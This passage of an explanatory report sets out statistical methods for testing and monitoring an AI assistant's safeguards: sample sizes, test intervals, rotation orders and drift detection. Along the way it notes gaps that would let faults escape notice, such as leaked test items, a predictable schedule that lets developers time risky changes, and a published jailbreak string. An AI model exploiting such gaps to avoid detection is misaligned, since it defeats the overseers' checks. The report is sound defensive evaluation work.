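Here m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. This correlation is 0 when paraphrases are no more alike than any other items, and 1 when they always pass or fail together. With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3.5. This reduces the effective sample from 300 to about 86 (300 / 3.5), which raises the upper limit from 1% to about 3.4%.

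*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this division a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each question have its own failure rate. For the 50 questions here, that model gives a limit of about 2.4%, so the division is cautious in this case.

Correlations can be much higher than 0.5. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, each rule produced about 45 questions. The correlation within a rule averaged 0.896 across 30 models, which gave a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130 questions. Accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error for a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

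The company can estimate ρ from its own results only if at least one item fails. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a formula that measures how scores within a cluster vary together. When every item passes, the scores don't vary, and the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The company then has to use the ρ from an earlier version that failed more often, or assume the worst case and count its 300 items as 50.

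Running the same item repeatedly has the same drawback. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on each model. No run failed in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, and a few pairs accounted for most of the failures.

Repeating a prompt catches some failures that a single run would miss. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, discussed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, four of 328 prompts drew a reply more harmful than a standard refusal, and one of those four drew such a reply only about half the time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. Matching the majority is a lenient standard for a safety function, since a prompt that fails in nine of 20 runs still has a safe majority.

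The company can best estimate a group's failure rate by running 300 different questions once each. It can save repeat runs for questions it already suspects cause failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that the estimate for a single prompt settles after about 20 to 50 runs.

### Testing risky cases more often

Suppose that 5% of real requests for help with fraud in long conversations are framed as role-play, and the company suspects that most failures occur there. A random sample of 300 requests would include about 15 role-plays, and if all 15 pass, the upper limit on the failure rate for role-plays is still 18%. If the company instead draws 150 role-plays and 150 other requests, and all of them pass, the limit for role-plays falls to 2%.

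The company then has to correct for this choice by weighting the results when it calculates the group's overall failure rate, as in importance sampling. Suppose six of the 300 tests fail, all of them role-plays. The raw failure rate is 2%, but role-plays made up half of the tests and only a twentieth of real requests. Each role-play result therefore gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each other result gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The weighted failure rate is 6 × 0.1/300, or 0.2%.

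Oversampling role-play requests can backfire if the suspicion that they fail more often is wrong. Each failure among the other requests counts 19 times as much as a role-play failure in the overall estimate. Even if a round has no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for the whole group is about 1.9%, compared with 1% for a plain random sample, because only 150 items cover 95% of the requests.

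*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, recommends a "defensive mixture", in which part of the test budget always goes to ordinary cases. It describes simulations of a drone and of a car following another car. A statistical model used each result to predict where failures were likely, and later tests concentrated there. The estimates varied less than with plain random sampling. But those systems have inputs that engineers can measure, such as distance and speed. The supplier has no comparable measurements for conversations, so it has to use labels like "role-play" and find out how common each one is in real traffic.

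It can't do this for its written items and adversarial attacks, because nobody knows how often they occur in real use. For real use, it has only the 100 replayed conversations. If those all pass, the limit is about 3% instead of 1%.

### What the limit assumes

Nessler and colleagues want developers to define the intended use precisely enough that someone could draw test cases from it at random. They object to fixed test sets for certification because information about the items can always leak into training. The supplier reuses 240 of each group's 300 items in the next round. The reused items remain valid evidence about each new version as long as the developers have never seen them. If they have leaked, only the 60 new items count, and 60 passes support a limit of about 5% on the failure rate.

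The scoring also has to be right. If the grader misses one failure in five at random, 300 recorded passes support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.25% instead of 1%. Systematic mistakes are worse, because running more items doesn't correct them. For example, a grader might pass every dangerous reply that has a warning at the top. Asking the same grader again doesn't help much either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

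Even with perfect sampling and scoring, the limit doesn't cover an attacker who picks the worst input. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's failure rate as the total probability, in use, of the inputs it gets wrong. An odd string of characters that defeats the refusal every time adds almost nothing to this total while nobody knows about it. Once somebody posts it online, thousands of people may use it, and the company's limit no longer applies because the mix of requests has changed.

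### Very low failure rates

For some systems even 0.01% is far too high. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that testing alone cannot show that critical equipment on civil aircraft meets the requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If an observer knows only that a program has run for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within another period of the same length. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of another billion. By the same reasoning, after 3,600 passes the supplier has about an even chance of a failure in the next 3,600 similar requests.

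In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, how long such tests would take for a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. With one copy running, the first failure would take about 1.1 million years, on average. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years.

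Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but run quickly in testing. If an input arrives once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second.

The pharmacy's handover is much closer to the exception. Only one conversation in 5,000 needs a handover, but a tester can send overdose messages continuously. At ten seconds each, the 29,956 conversations needed for a limit of 0.01% would take about three and a half days. Scoring is the bottleneck, as Butler and Finelli also warned. A pharmacist who spends two minutes on each conversation would need about 1,000 hours.

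Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and found that it still held, although cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. The main doubts had shifted towards whether the test equipment and scoring could be trusted. They also denied having proposed the fixed limit that other writers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. How much testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence and money available.

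According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the most critical systems, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate through such testing.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

Testers usually know something about a system before they start. A Bayesian calculation represents this knowledge as a prior, which gives the probability of each failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. Few people can honestly specify a complete prior, so in conservative Bayesian inference the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%". The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement.

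Suppose the supplier can defend that statement for one of its groups and wants to show that the failure rate is no more than 1%. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is just above 1%. After 83 passes, the probability that the rate is within the target reaches 95%. Without the earlier evidence, the company needed 299 passes for its 95% limit, though the two 95% figures don't mean quite the same thing.

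If the company could say only something vaguer, such as that it was 90% confident the failure rate was 1% or less, no number of passed tests would raise that confidence. The worst-case prior would put the good and bad possibilities just on either side of 1%, too close together for any test to separate.

So the saving depends on where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n projects so far. With no other information, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the supplier would need eight earlier versions in a row that met the 0.1% target, and showing this by testing takes 2,995 passes per version. The new version would also have to resemble the old ones closely, which is doubtful after a change of model.

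Assessors of conventional software sometimes start by assuming there is a real chance that the program has no faults. Bensalem and colleagues reject this assumption for machine learning because failures in learned models are too easy to find.

Conservative assumptions can also make testing much longer. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) took three reliability claims that each needed 4,602 failure-free demands under a standard prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely. When they specified only part of that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, the claims needed between about 39,000 and 52,000. One failure raised the requirement to more than 9,000 demands under the standard prior and more than 52,000 under the conservative ones. The method therefore saves tests only when the earlier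 evidence is strong.

A perfect record can even reduce confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models an assessor who allows a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated. As passes accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. Even a good system should eventually fail an independent test, so a long enough run without failures makes it more plausible that the tests are too easy or the scoring is broken.

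The supplier can check the scoring with little effort by adding 50 different conversations that it knows are failures to the ones the grader scores. If the grader catches all 50, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6% on its miss rate for failures of that kind.

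## Setting the interval and the order of rotation

A clean round shows that a behaviour group worked when the company tested it. If the safety function breaks the next morning, it stays broken until the group is tested again, four weeks later in the supplier's schedule. Testing more often shortens the wait but costs money. A better order can shorten it for some faults without extra tests.

### The average chance that a safety function is broken

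Engineers express the effect of the test interval as the average probability that a safety function is broken when it is needed. The simplest calculation covers a single safety function and assumes that failures occur at a constant rate λ, that every test finds any failure, and that staff repair it at once.

Just after a passed test, the probability that the function is broken is zero. After t weeks it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. The probability therefore climbs in nearly a straight line until the next test, when it reaches λτ (τ is the time between tests) and drops back to zero. The average height of such a line is half its peak:

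average probability of being broken ≈ λτ/2

Suppose a group breaks at a rate of 0.01 per week, or about once in two years, and the company tests it every four weeks. The formula gives 0.01 × 4/2 = 0.02, and the exact answer is 0.0197. The approximation gets worse as λτ grows, but it errs on the cautious side. When λτ is 1, it gives 0.5, while the exact answer is 0.37.

The same result follows from the length of a failure. A fault is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts τ/2 before a test finds it. Other delays add to this time. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, include the average repair time R, which gives λ(τ/2 + R). If the supplier needs three weeks to retrain the model, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.05, and testing twice as often lowers it only to 0.04.

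Unlike a valve, which either closes or doesn't, a model rarely fails on every request, so the company has to define "broken", for example as a failure rate above 1%. The 0.02 is then the share of time that a group spends above that rate. If a broken group typically lets through 10% of dangerous requests, these periods add 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 percentage points, to the long-run share of dangerous requests that get through.

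### Faults that the regular tests miss

Regular tests don't find everything, so Rausand and Lundteigen divide the failure rate in two. With test coverage C, faults that the regular test can reveal arrive at the rate Cλ and last τ/2 on average. The rest arrive at the rate (1 − C)λ and stay hidden until a more thorough test, which happens every T weeks:

average probability of being broken ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2

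In the supplier's case, the thorough test might be a yearly exercise in which an outside team attacks the whole system for several weeks. With λ = 0.01, τ = 4, T = 52 and C = 0.8, the first term is 0.016 and the second is 0.052, for a total of 0.068. The regular tests miss only a fifth of the faults, but these contribute about three quarters of the total because each lasts 26 weeks on average instead of two.

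This affects where the company should spend its money.

| Change to the schedule | Average probability of being broken |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.068 |
| Test every group every two weeks, which doubles the weekly load | 0.060 |
| Widen the regular tests so that coverage rises to 90% | 0.044 |
| Hold the thorough exercise twice a year | 0.042 |

Doubling the weekly load helps least. Rausand and Lundteigen write that plants add partial tests either to improve safety while keeping the full test as frequent as before, or to save money by doing the full test less often. Saving money this way would be risky for the supplier. If it relied on its weekly rounds to justify an outside exercise every two years, the probability would rise to 0.12.

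All these figures depend on C, and Rausand and Lundteigen warn that even a perfect formula cannot make up for an unrealistic coverage value. To estimate coverage for a valve, they multiply each failure mode's share of past failures, taken from industry databases, by the chance that the test reveals that failure mode, then add up the results. The chance of revealing a fault depends on whether the fault can show up in this kind of test and whether the test's result can be trusted.

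The company has no industry database, but it can do something similar with its own incidents. Suppose it knows of 20 failures of the safety function. Ten followed model updates, and the regular tests would have revealed nine of them. Six followed changes to the system prompt or the classifier, and the tests would have revealed all six. The other four came from new attacks, and the tests would have revealed one. The tests would therefore have revealed 16 of the 20 failures, or 80%. New attacks are the main gap, since they account for three of the four missed failures.

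With only twenty incidents, however, the 95% confidence interval for C runs from 56% to 94%, so the probability of being broken could range from about 0.03 to 0.12, even if λ is right. The true coverage is probably below 80%, because the list contains only faults that somebody found.

The formula also assumes that a fault missed by one regular test will be missed by all the later ones. That is reasonable for a valve whose test never checks for leaks. Rausand and Lundteigen note that coverage can also be read as the chance that a test detects a fault that is present, and that this chance might vary. If every regular test had an independent 80% chance of finding any fault, the average time to find one would be only three weeks, and the probability of being broken would be 0.03. The supplier's tests probably fall between these two cases. Replacing 60 of a group's 300 items each time creates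 a new chance to find what the old items missed, but new items will not help if their writers never think of the relevant situation.

### Fixed or random rotation

The supplier tests 12 of its 48 groups each week. Suppose one group breaks and the supplier finds the fault whenever it tests that group. With a fixed rotation, finding the fault takes two weeks on average and four at most.

The company could instead draw 12 groups at random each week. Each draw then has a one in four chance of including the broken group, so it takes four draws on average to find it. The first draw comes half a week after the fault, on average, and the other three take another three weeks, for an average delay of 3.5 weeks. The delay has no upper limit, and the chance that eight draws in a row miss the group is 0.75^8, or 10%. With λ = 0.01, the average probability that a group is broken is 0.035, compared with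 0.02 for the fixed rotation.

Random draws have the advantage of being unpredictable. With a fixed rotation, developers know that a group tested on Monday won't come up again for four weeks. A team in a hurry could release a risky change to the fraud safeguards just after the fraud tests, or tidy up the configuration just before them.

Even if everyone is honest, a fixed rotation can cause trouble when it coincides with another schedule. If the company updates its model every four weeks, on the day the rotation restarts, the first 12 groups are always tested right after an update, while the last 12 wait three weeks. A fault that updates tend to cause in the last 12 groups will therefore last longer each time than one in the first 12.

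One compromise is to test every group once per four-week cycle but shuffle the order each cycle. A group might be tested in the first week of one cycle and the last week of the next, so the longest possible wait is seven weeks, but the average is 2.3. Developers can still work out that a group tested in the first week won't be tested again until the next cycle. To counter this, the company can test two surprise groups a week as well, drawn from the 36 that aren't due. This adds 600 items, a sixth of the normal load.

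The value of unpredictability depends on who knows the schedule. If the testers keep it secret, a fixed order may surprise the developers nearly as well as a random one, at least until they notice the pattern. Outside attackers hardly matter, since they can attack on any day. The pharmacy's supplier has no particular reason to find out which group is due, so the pharmacy should use a fixed rotation, which has the shorter delay.

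### Covering every kind and setting each week

Many faults affect more than one group. An update might weaken refusals of requests about explosives in all four settings, or a routing error in the API might bypass the classifier for all 12 kinds of request. The order of rotation affects how soon the tests detect such a fault.

The simplest order to organise is to test three kinds of request a week, each in all four settings. But if the explosives tests come in the first week of the cycle and an update breaks those refusals a day later, the company won't find out for almost a month. If it tests one setting a week instead, it can be just as slow to find a fault that affects a whole setting.

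A balanced order avoids both delays. Every week it includes each kind of request once and each setting three times:

| Kinds of request | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, illegal firearms, terrorist recruitment | Chat | API | Tools | Long |
| Chemical weapons, malicious software, child sexual abuse | API | Tools | Long | Chat |
| Nuclear weapons, attacks on power and water, human trafficking | Tools | Long | Chat | API |
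| Explosives, violent attacks, large-scale fraud | Long | Chat | API | Tools |

After four weeks, the company has tested all 48 groups once, as it would with any other fixed rotation. But with this order, a fault that affects a whole kind or a whole setting shows up in the next weekly round. The table also puts the four most similar kinds (biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and explosives) in different rows. If an update weakens refusals about all four only in long conversations, the company still tests one of the affected groups every week.

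The average delay in weeks, with the longest possible delay in brackets, is as follows:

| What breaks | Balanced order | Three kinds a week | 12 groups at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 2 (4) | 2 (4) | 3.5 (no limit) |
| One kind, in every setting | 0.5 (1) | 2 (4) | 0.9 (no limit) |
| One setting, for every kind | 0.5 (1) | 0.5 (1) | 0.5 (no limit) |

Random draws are fairly good at catching these wider faults because they are likely to include at least one of the affected groups. For a fault in one kind of request, that chance is 70% in each round.

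The table still assumes that a test of a broken group always finds the fault, but a test can miss a small one. The balanced order can find a small fault sooner, even though it gives each kind only 300 items a week, while testing three kinds a week gives each of them 1,200 items at once. Suppose the fault makes 0.5% of explosives requests succeed, and a single failure is enough to prompt a closer look. The balanced order has a 78% chance of producing that failure in the first week and a 95% chance within two. If the company tests three kinds a week and explosives are equally likely to come up in any of the four weeks, the chances are 25% and 50%. By the end of the fourth week, both orders have used 1,200 explosives items and have the same 99.8% chance.

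The balanced order takes more work to run, because the testers need the simulated tools and the long-conversation set-up every week instead of once a month. It works well with shuffling, because each of the four weekly sets is balanced by itself. The company can therefore run the sets in a different order in each cycle and still detect the wider faults quickly.

The order balances only the two features that define the groups. To catch a fault that affects, say, one language, the company has to spread its languages across the items in every weekly set.

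### Staggered testing in nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry calls this kind of rotation a staggered test basis. Under it, a plant that stops to refuel every 18 months tests each of its n channels every n × 18 months. TSTF's 2003 proposal to the NRC, TSTF-450, applied this schedule to the integrated test, in which a crew sends emergency signals to a whole train of equipment and checks how the equipment responds.

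Besides citing savings in wear, radiation and cost, TSTF argued that the test itself could cause accidents. During such tests at various plants, staff had mistakenly let water into the containment sump and overfilled a storage tank. Crews often had to repeat part of the test because someone had started a stopwatch at the wrong time, but real failures were rare. Testing one train at a time would also leave the other complete and available throughout the shutdown.

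TSTF did not ask plants to accept the longer interval on these grounds alone. Each plant had to go through three steps:

1. List the components and functions that the integrated test covers.
2. Set aside those that another test or activity already shows to be working.
3. For the rest, put the longer interval into the plant's risk model and calculate how much the risk rises.

The argument depends on the second step, because TSTF's claim that the added risk would be negligible assumed that the plant tested most of the components separately and more often. For a component that only the integrated test checks, λτ/2 doubles when the interval goes from 18 to 36 months. The supplier can likewise sort its behaviour groups by whether a more frequent check also covers them. An hourly automatic check would reveal a complete breakdown of refusals in chat within the hour, so the rotation matters less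 for that fault. It matters more for fraud in long conversations, which may go unchecked between scheduled tests.

The request was still waiting for NRC review in January 2005, according to the status list in Hearn (2005), *Summary of January 26, 2005, Category 2 Meeting*. TSTF's *Active Travelers Status Report* (2006) shows that by February 2006 the NRC had sent a letter rejecting the technical report behind the request, and the plant owners were trying to answer the objections. The NRC was reviewing a revised version of the report in April 2008, nearly five years after the request. It is unclear whether the NRC ever granted TSTF-450.

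The NRC's staff asked how a plant could spot a trend in failures if it tested each train only once in 36 months, a doubt that applies to any slow rotation. Gresham (2008), in *Response to Request for Additional Information issued March 28, 2008*, replied for Westinghouse, the company behind the report, that plants would still collect new data every 18 months because they would test one train at each stop. That answer works only if the trains are alike enough for one train's results to be evidence about the other. The supplier's groups are less alike than two trains with the same pumps and valves, but the balanced order helps by giving the supplier some evidence about every kind and every setting each week.

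The NRC's staff also pointed to a planned change that would let plants with a sound risk model alter most of their test intervals without asking first, which may have made the separate request less important. Such an arrangement now exists, called the Surveillance Frequency Control Program, and TSTF asked in May 2023 to extend it, according to the NRC's *Acceptance for Review Regarding Traveler Technical Specifications Task Force -596, Revision 0*.

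### Estimating how often a safety function breaks

TSTF could point to years of tests in which the equipment had usually passed. The supplier has a much shorter record, and its failures come from changes instead of wear. It can still estimate λ by listing the kinds of change that could break a group, then multiplying how often each one happens by the chance that it breaks any given group. The figures here are invented:

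| Kind of change | How often | Chance of breaking a given group | Contribution to λ per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model update | Every 10 weeks | 3% | 0.003 |
| Change to the system prompt, classifier or routing | Every week | 0.3% | 0.003 |
| New attack that becomes widely known | Every 4 weeks | 1.6% | 0.004 |
| Total | | | 0.010 |

The company can usually count the changes it makes itself, but the chances of a break are much harder to estimate. Suppose ten model updates have all left a particular group unbroken. The chance that an update breaks that group could still be as high as 26% by the formula for a run of passes, which is nearly nine times the figure in the table.

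Pooling all 48 groups gives 480 cases from ten updates, but the cases are not independent, because one bad update can break many groups. Suppose 14 of the 480 cases were breaks, for an estimated rate of 2.9%, and 12 of the 14 came from the same update. The company would have learned little more than that one update in ten caused serious trouble, and the next bad one might break two groups or forty. Future updates may also differ from past ones, particularly when the company moves to a new generation of model.

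The company can check λ by comparing it with the number of faults it finds. At 0.01 per week, 48 groups should produce about 25 faults a year. If the company found only three last year, that suggests a λ of about 0.0012, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.0002 to 0.0035, assuming the three were unrelated. Either the estimate in the table was much too high or the tests are missing most of the faults, and the company can't tell which from the count alone.

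The formula λτ/2 assumes that a fault may appear at any time, but the company knows the date of each model update. If it tests all 48 groups straight after each update, it almost immediately finds the faults that its regular items can reveal, and these no longer contribute to the first term. The total falls only from 0.068 to 0.063, because the regular items miss the same fifth of the faults whenever the company runs them.

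The pharmacy can't count the changes, because its supplier may update the model without saying so. It could ask the supplier how often the model changes, or check how often its own results have shifted without explanation, but either figure would be little better than a guess.

### Choosing an interval when λ is uncertain

The probability of being broken is proportional to λ, so a tenfold error in λ produces a tenfold error in the result. The company shouldn't use a figure like 0.068 as evidence that the assistant is safe. Comparisons between schedules are more reliable because λ cancels out. For any λ, random draws leave a one-group fault in place 1.75 times as long as a fixed rotation does, and the faults that the regular tests miss account for three quarters of the total in the example.

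The company can also choose an interval without using λ, by estimating how much harm a fault would do before a test found it. Suppose users make 500 dangerous requests a week in one of the fraud groups, and a broken safeguard lets through 10% of them. Fifty requests succeed each week, so a four-week rotation allows 100 successes on average and 200 at worst. For the pharmacy, suppose 20 of the assistant's 100,000 monthly conversations call for a handover, spread evenly over its 12 groups. If handovers fail completely in one group, then with a three-month rotation the assistant misses two or three handovers on average, and five at worst, before the pharmacists find out.

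Some groups need a shorter interval than others. If users make 20 dangerous requests a week in one of the biological weapons groups, the same fault lets two through each week, or an average of four before the next test if the group is tested every four weeks. Weekly testing would reduce that average to one. But testing all four biological weapons groups every week takes up four of the 12 weekly places. The other 44 groups share the remaining eight, so each is tested only every 5.5 weeks.

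To decide whether this is a good trade, the company can give each group a weight w, the rate at which the group breaks multiplied by the harm done per week while it is broken. If τ is the number of weeks between a group's tests, the expected harm per week is the sum of wτ/2 over all groups, and the number of group tests per week is the sum of 1/τ. For a fixed number of tests per week, the expected harm is smallest when each τ is proportional to 1/√w, so a group with four times the weight should be tested twice as often. Testing the biological weapons groups weekly and the others every 5.5 weeks is therefore the best division if each biological weapons group has about 30 times (5.5 squared) the weight of each other group.

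The weights still depend on λ and on a judgement about harm, but the square root reduces the effect of errors. If the company overestimates one group's λ by a factor of four, it tests that group about twice as often as it should.

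## Telling real degradation from noise

Suppose the supplier's group for fraud in chat had three failures in 300 items last time and has nine now. The measured failure rate has tripled, from 1% to 3%, but the gap is only about 1.75 standard errors. A standard error here is the typical size of a chance difference between two rounds like these. By the usual convention, a difference counts as real only if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance alone 5% of the time.

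Nine failures fall short of that threshold, but a comparison this small would miss a real tripling of the failure rate more than half the time. Much of the uncertainty comes from the earlier round, since three failures in 300 are consistent with any true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If years of records had shown a normal rate of 1%, nine failures would be strong evidence of a problem, because a round that bad would happen by chance only about once in 280 rounds. The company can also learn more from its two existing rounds by looking at which items failed.

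### Comparing the same items

If both rounds use the same items, the company can set aside every item that had the same result twice. The remaining items are flips, which either passed before and fail now or failed before and pass now. If the assistant hasn't changed, a flip is equally likely to go either way. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, build their method on this idea, which the statistician McNemar published in 1947. Given the total number of flips, they calculate the chance that an unchanged assistant would have at least as many flips from pass to fail as the tester found.

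The same totals, three failures and then nine, can give quite different answers:

| Old failures that fail again | New failures | New passes | Chance of a split this bad if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 3.5% |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 5.5% |
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 7.3% |

If failures rise from three to nine between tests and the original three items fail again, that is fairly good evidence of real degradation. If all nine failures are new and the original three items now pass, the items are probably just noisy.

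The supplier replaces 60 of each group's 300 items every round, which would normally leave 240 to compare with the previous round. If it runs the new items alongside the old ones for one round before counting them, all 300 have an earlier result. Here too, paraphrases add less information than unrelated items, so software such as *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters of related items to estimate the uncertainty.

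Pairing helps more when the same items fail consistently. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of 2.2 on a typical benchmark, where a model gets half the questions right and a tenth of the scores flip. The gain is smaller when failures are rare, and there is none in the last row of the table.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested whether cheaper ways of running a model make it worse. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, twice with identical settings on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of the scores flipped. Different software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. Rounding errors in the arithmetic can change a reply even with random word choice switched off. None of these runs showed a significant loss of accuracy. A version that stored part of its working memory less precisely lost 0.79 percentage points of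 accuracy. By the paired test, the chance of such a loss would be about two in 100,000 if the model's underlying accuracy had not changed.

They also recommend dropping items that are unlikely to flip, since these take compute without helping the comparison. In one large benchmark, nearly half the questions gave the same result in all ten trial runs. That advice suits small losses of precision, which mostly affect borderline questions. It is risky for a safety function, because a bad update could break previously consistent refusals.

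### Counting disagreements between versions

A tester can also count flips without deciding which outcome was right. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed language models, propose this statistic for two successive versions of a system:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request and g is the type of outcome the system chose, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. In practice, D is the share of a saved set of requests for which the two versions chose different types of outcome. The pharmacy could measure this with little effort. If its assistant chooses a different type of outcome in February than in January for nine of 300 saved conversations, D is 3%.

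To interpret that figure, the pharmacy needs a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged system. If it had run the conversations twice in January and found six differences, most of February's 3% could be noise. Kübler and colleagues object to flip counts for this reason. Two of their compressed models had nearly the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had lost accuracy. D doesn't show direction either, because ten lost handovers give the same figure as five lost and five gained. Abbas and colleagues themselves use a nonzero value only to identify which requests to inspect.

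The statistic D can't detect a change in what the assistant tells people if the type of outcome stays the same. Suppose a customer asks how many paracetamol tablets are safe in a day. In January the assistant answers correctly, but in February it gives a dangerous number. Both outcomes are "answer", so D shows no change. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the content as well. Their paper is conceptual, and they didn't test the statistic on a real system.

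### Twelve comparisons a week

The supplier tests 12 groups a week. If it compares each group with its previous round at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. It can expect about 31 false alarms a year. Exact tests produce fewer when there are only a handful of failures, because only a few p-values are possible. Staff who keep investigating alarms and finding nothing will soon investigate less carefully.

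The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each group then has a threshold of 0.42%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a week to 5% or less. The drawback is that a group now needs eight new failures with no new passes to trigger an alarm, instead of five.

Holm's method is slightly more likely than Bonferroni's to detect real degradation. The company sorts the 12 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5%/12, the second with 5%/11 and so on, and flags results until one exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It compares the first p-value with 5%/12, the second with twice that, the third with three times that and so on, and flags every result up to the last one that meets its threshold.

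Suppose the four lowest p-values in a week are 0.1%, 0.6%, 1.1% and 3.1%. Bonferroni and Holm flag only the first result, while Benjamini-Hochberg flags the first three. The less strict method is probably better for a safety function, because a false alarm takes a few hours to check, while a missed fault may let dangerous replies through for another month. Whichever method it chooses, the company has to count every comparison it made, including the unremarkable ones. *evalci* does this by default.

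Small effects become harder to detect as the number of comparisons to correct for grows. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models in pairs, 666 pairs in all, using 100 items each. Correcting for all 666 comparisons raised the smallest effect it could reliably detect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations.

The company can also test whether anything got worse that week. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to do so. Pooling all the flips works best if the damage is spread over many groups, while looking only at the group with the largest drop works best if one group is affected. Fisher's method, which combines the separate results, falls between the two. Kübler and colleagues suggest raising an alarm if any of the three tests detects a drop. This could in theory triple the false-alarm rate, but it usually didn't in their simulations.

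### Catching a slow decline

These comparisons are little use against a safety function that gets slightly worse every few weeks, because each round looks much like the one before it. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the small excesses across rounds. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, traces this line of work to a 1954 paper by Page and argues that operators should monitor deployed models in the same way, including for changes in how they refuse.

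The supplier's explosives tests total 300 items a week under the balanced rotation. In this example, they normally produce three failures a week. The company keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each week it adds the number of failures and subtracts an allowance of four, resetting the total to zero if it turns negative. It investigates when the total reaches six.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
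|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The alarm comes in week 9. No week had more than six failures, and even a healthy system has six or more about one week in twelve.

An allowance of four is roughly the best choice for detecting a rise from three failures a week to five. The limit of six sets the balance between false alarms and delay. With these settings, a system that averages three failures a week sets off a false alarm about once in 130 weeks. If the average rises to five, the alarm comes after about six weeks. A rule that reacted to any single week with eight or more failures would take longer to detect that rise, about seven and a half weeks, and would raise false alarms more often, about once in 87 weeks. Separate charts for each of the 12 kinds of request would together raise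 a false alarm about every 11 weeks.

CUSUM charts are less good at detecting sudden jumps. Nine failures in one week would raise the total from zero to only five, just below the limit, so the company should also keep a limit for single rounds.

They are also sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the normal average is four failures rather than three, false alarms come about every 16 weeks instead of every 130, and 12 weeks of records aren't enough to tell the two averages apart. If long conversations usually fail more often than chat, the weeks that test them need a larger allowance. A wrong assumption about the data can also delay detection. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a CUSUM built on an unsuitable statistical model was 41 tokens late in detecting the point at which a model starts making things up within a reply.

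### Tests that allow constant checking

Ordinary significance tests are valid only if the tester decides in advance when to check the results. If the company compares the current assistant with the original every week and stops as soon as it sees a significant difference, it will eventually find one by chance, even if the assistant hasn't changed. Several newer methods stay valid no matter how often the tester checks.

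Richter, He and colleagues (2024) use a test based on betting in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The tester starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. In that case, the tester can't expect to profit, and the chance that the £1 ever grows to £20 is at most 5%. If it reaches £20, the tester raises the alarm.

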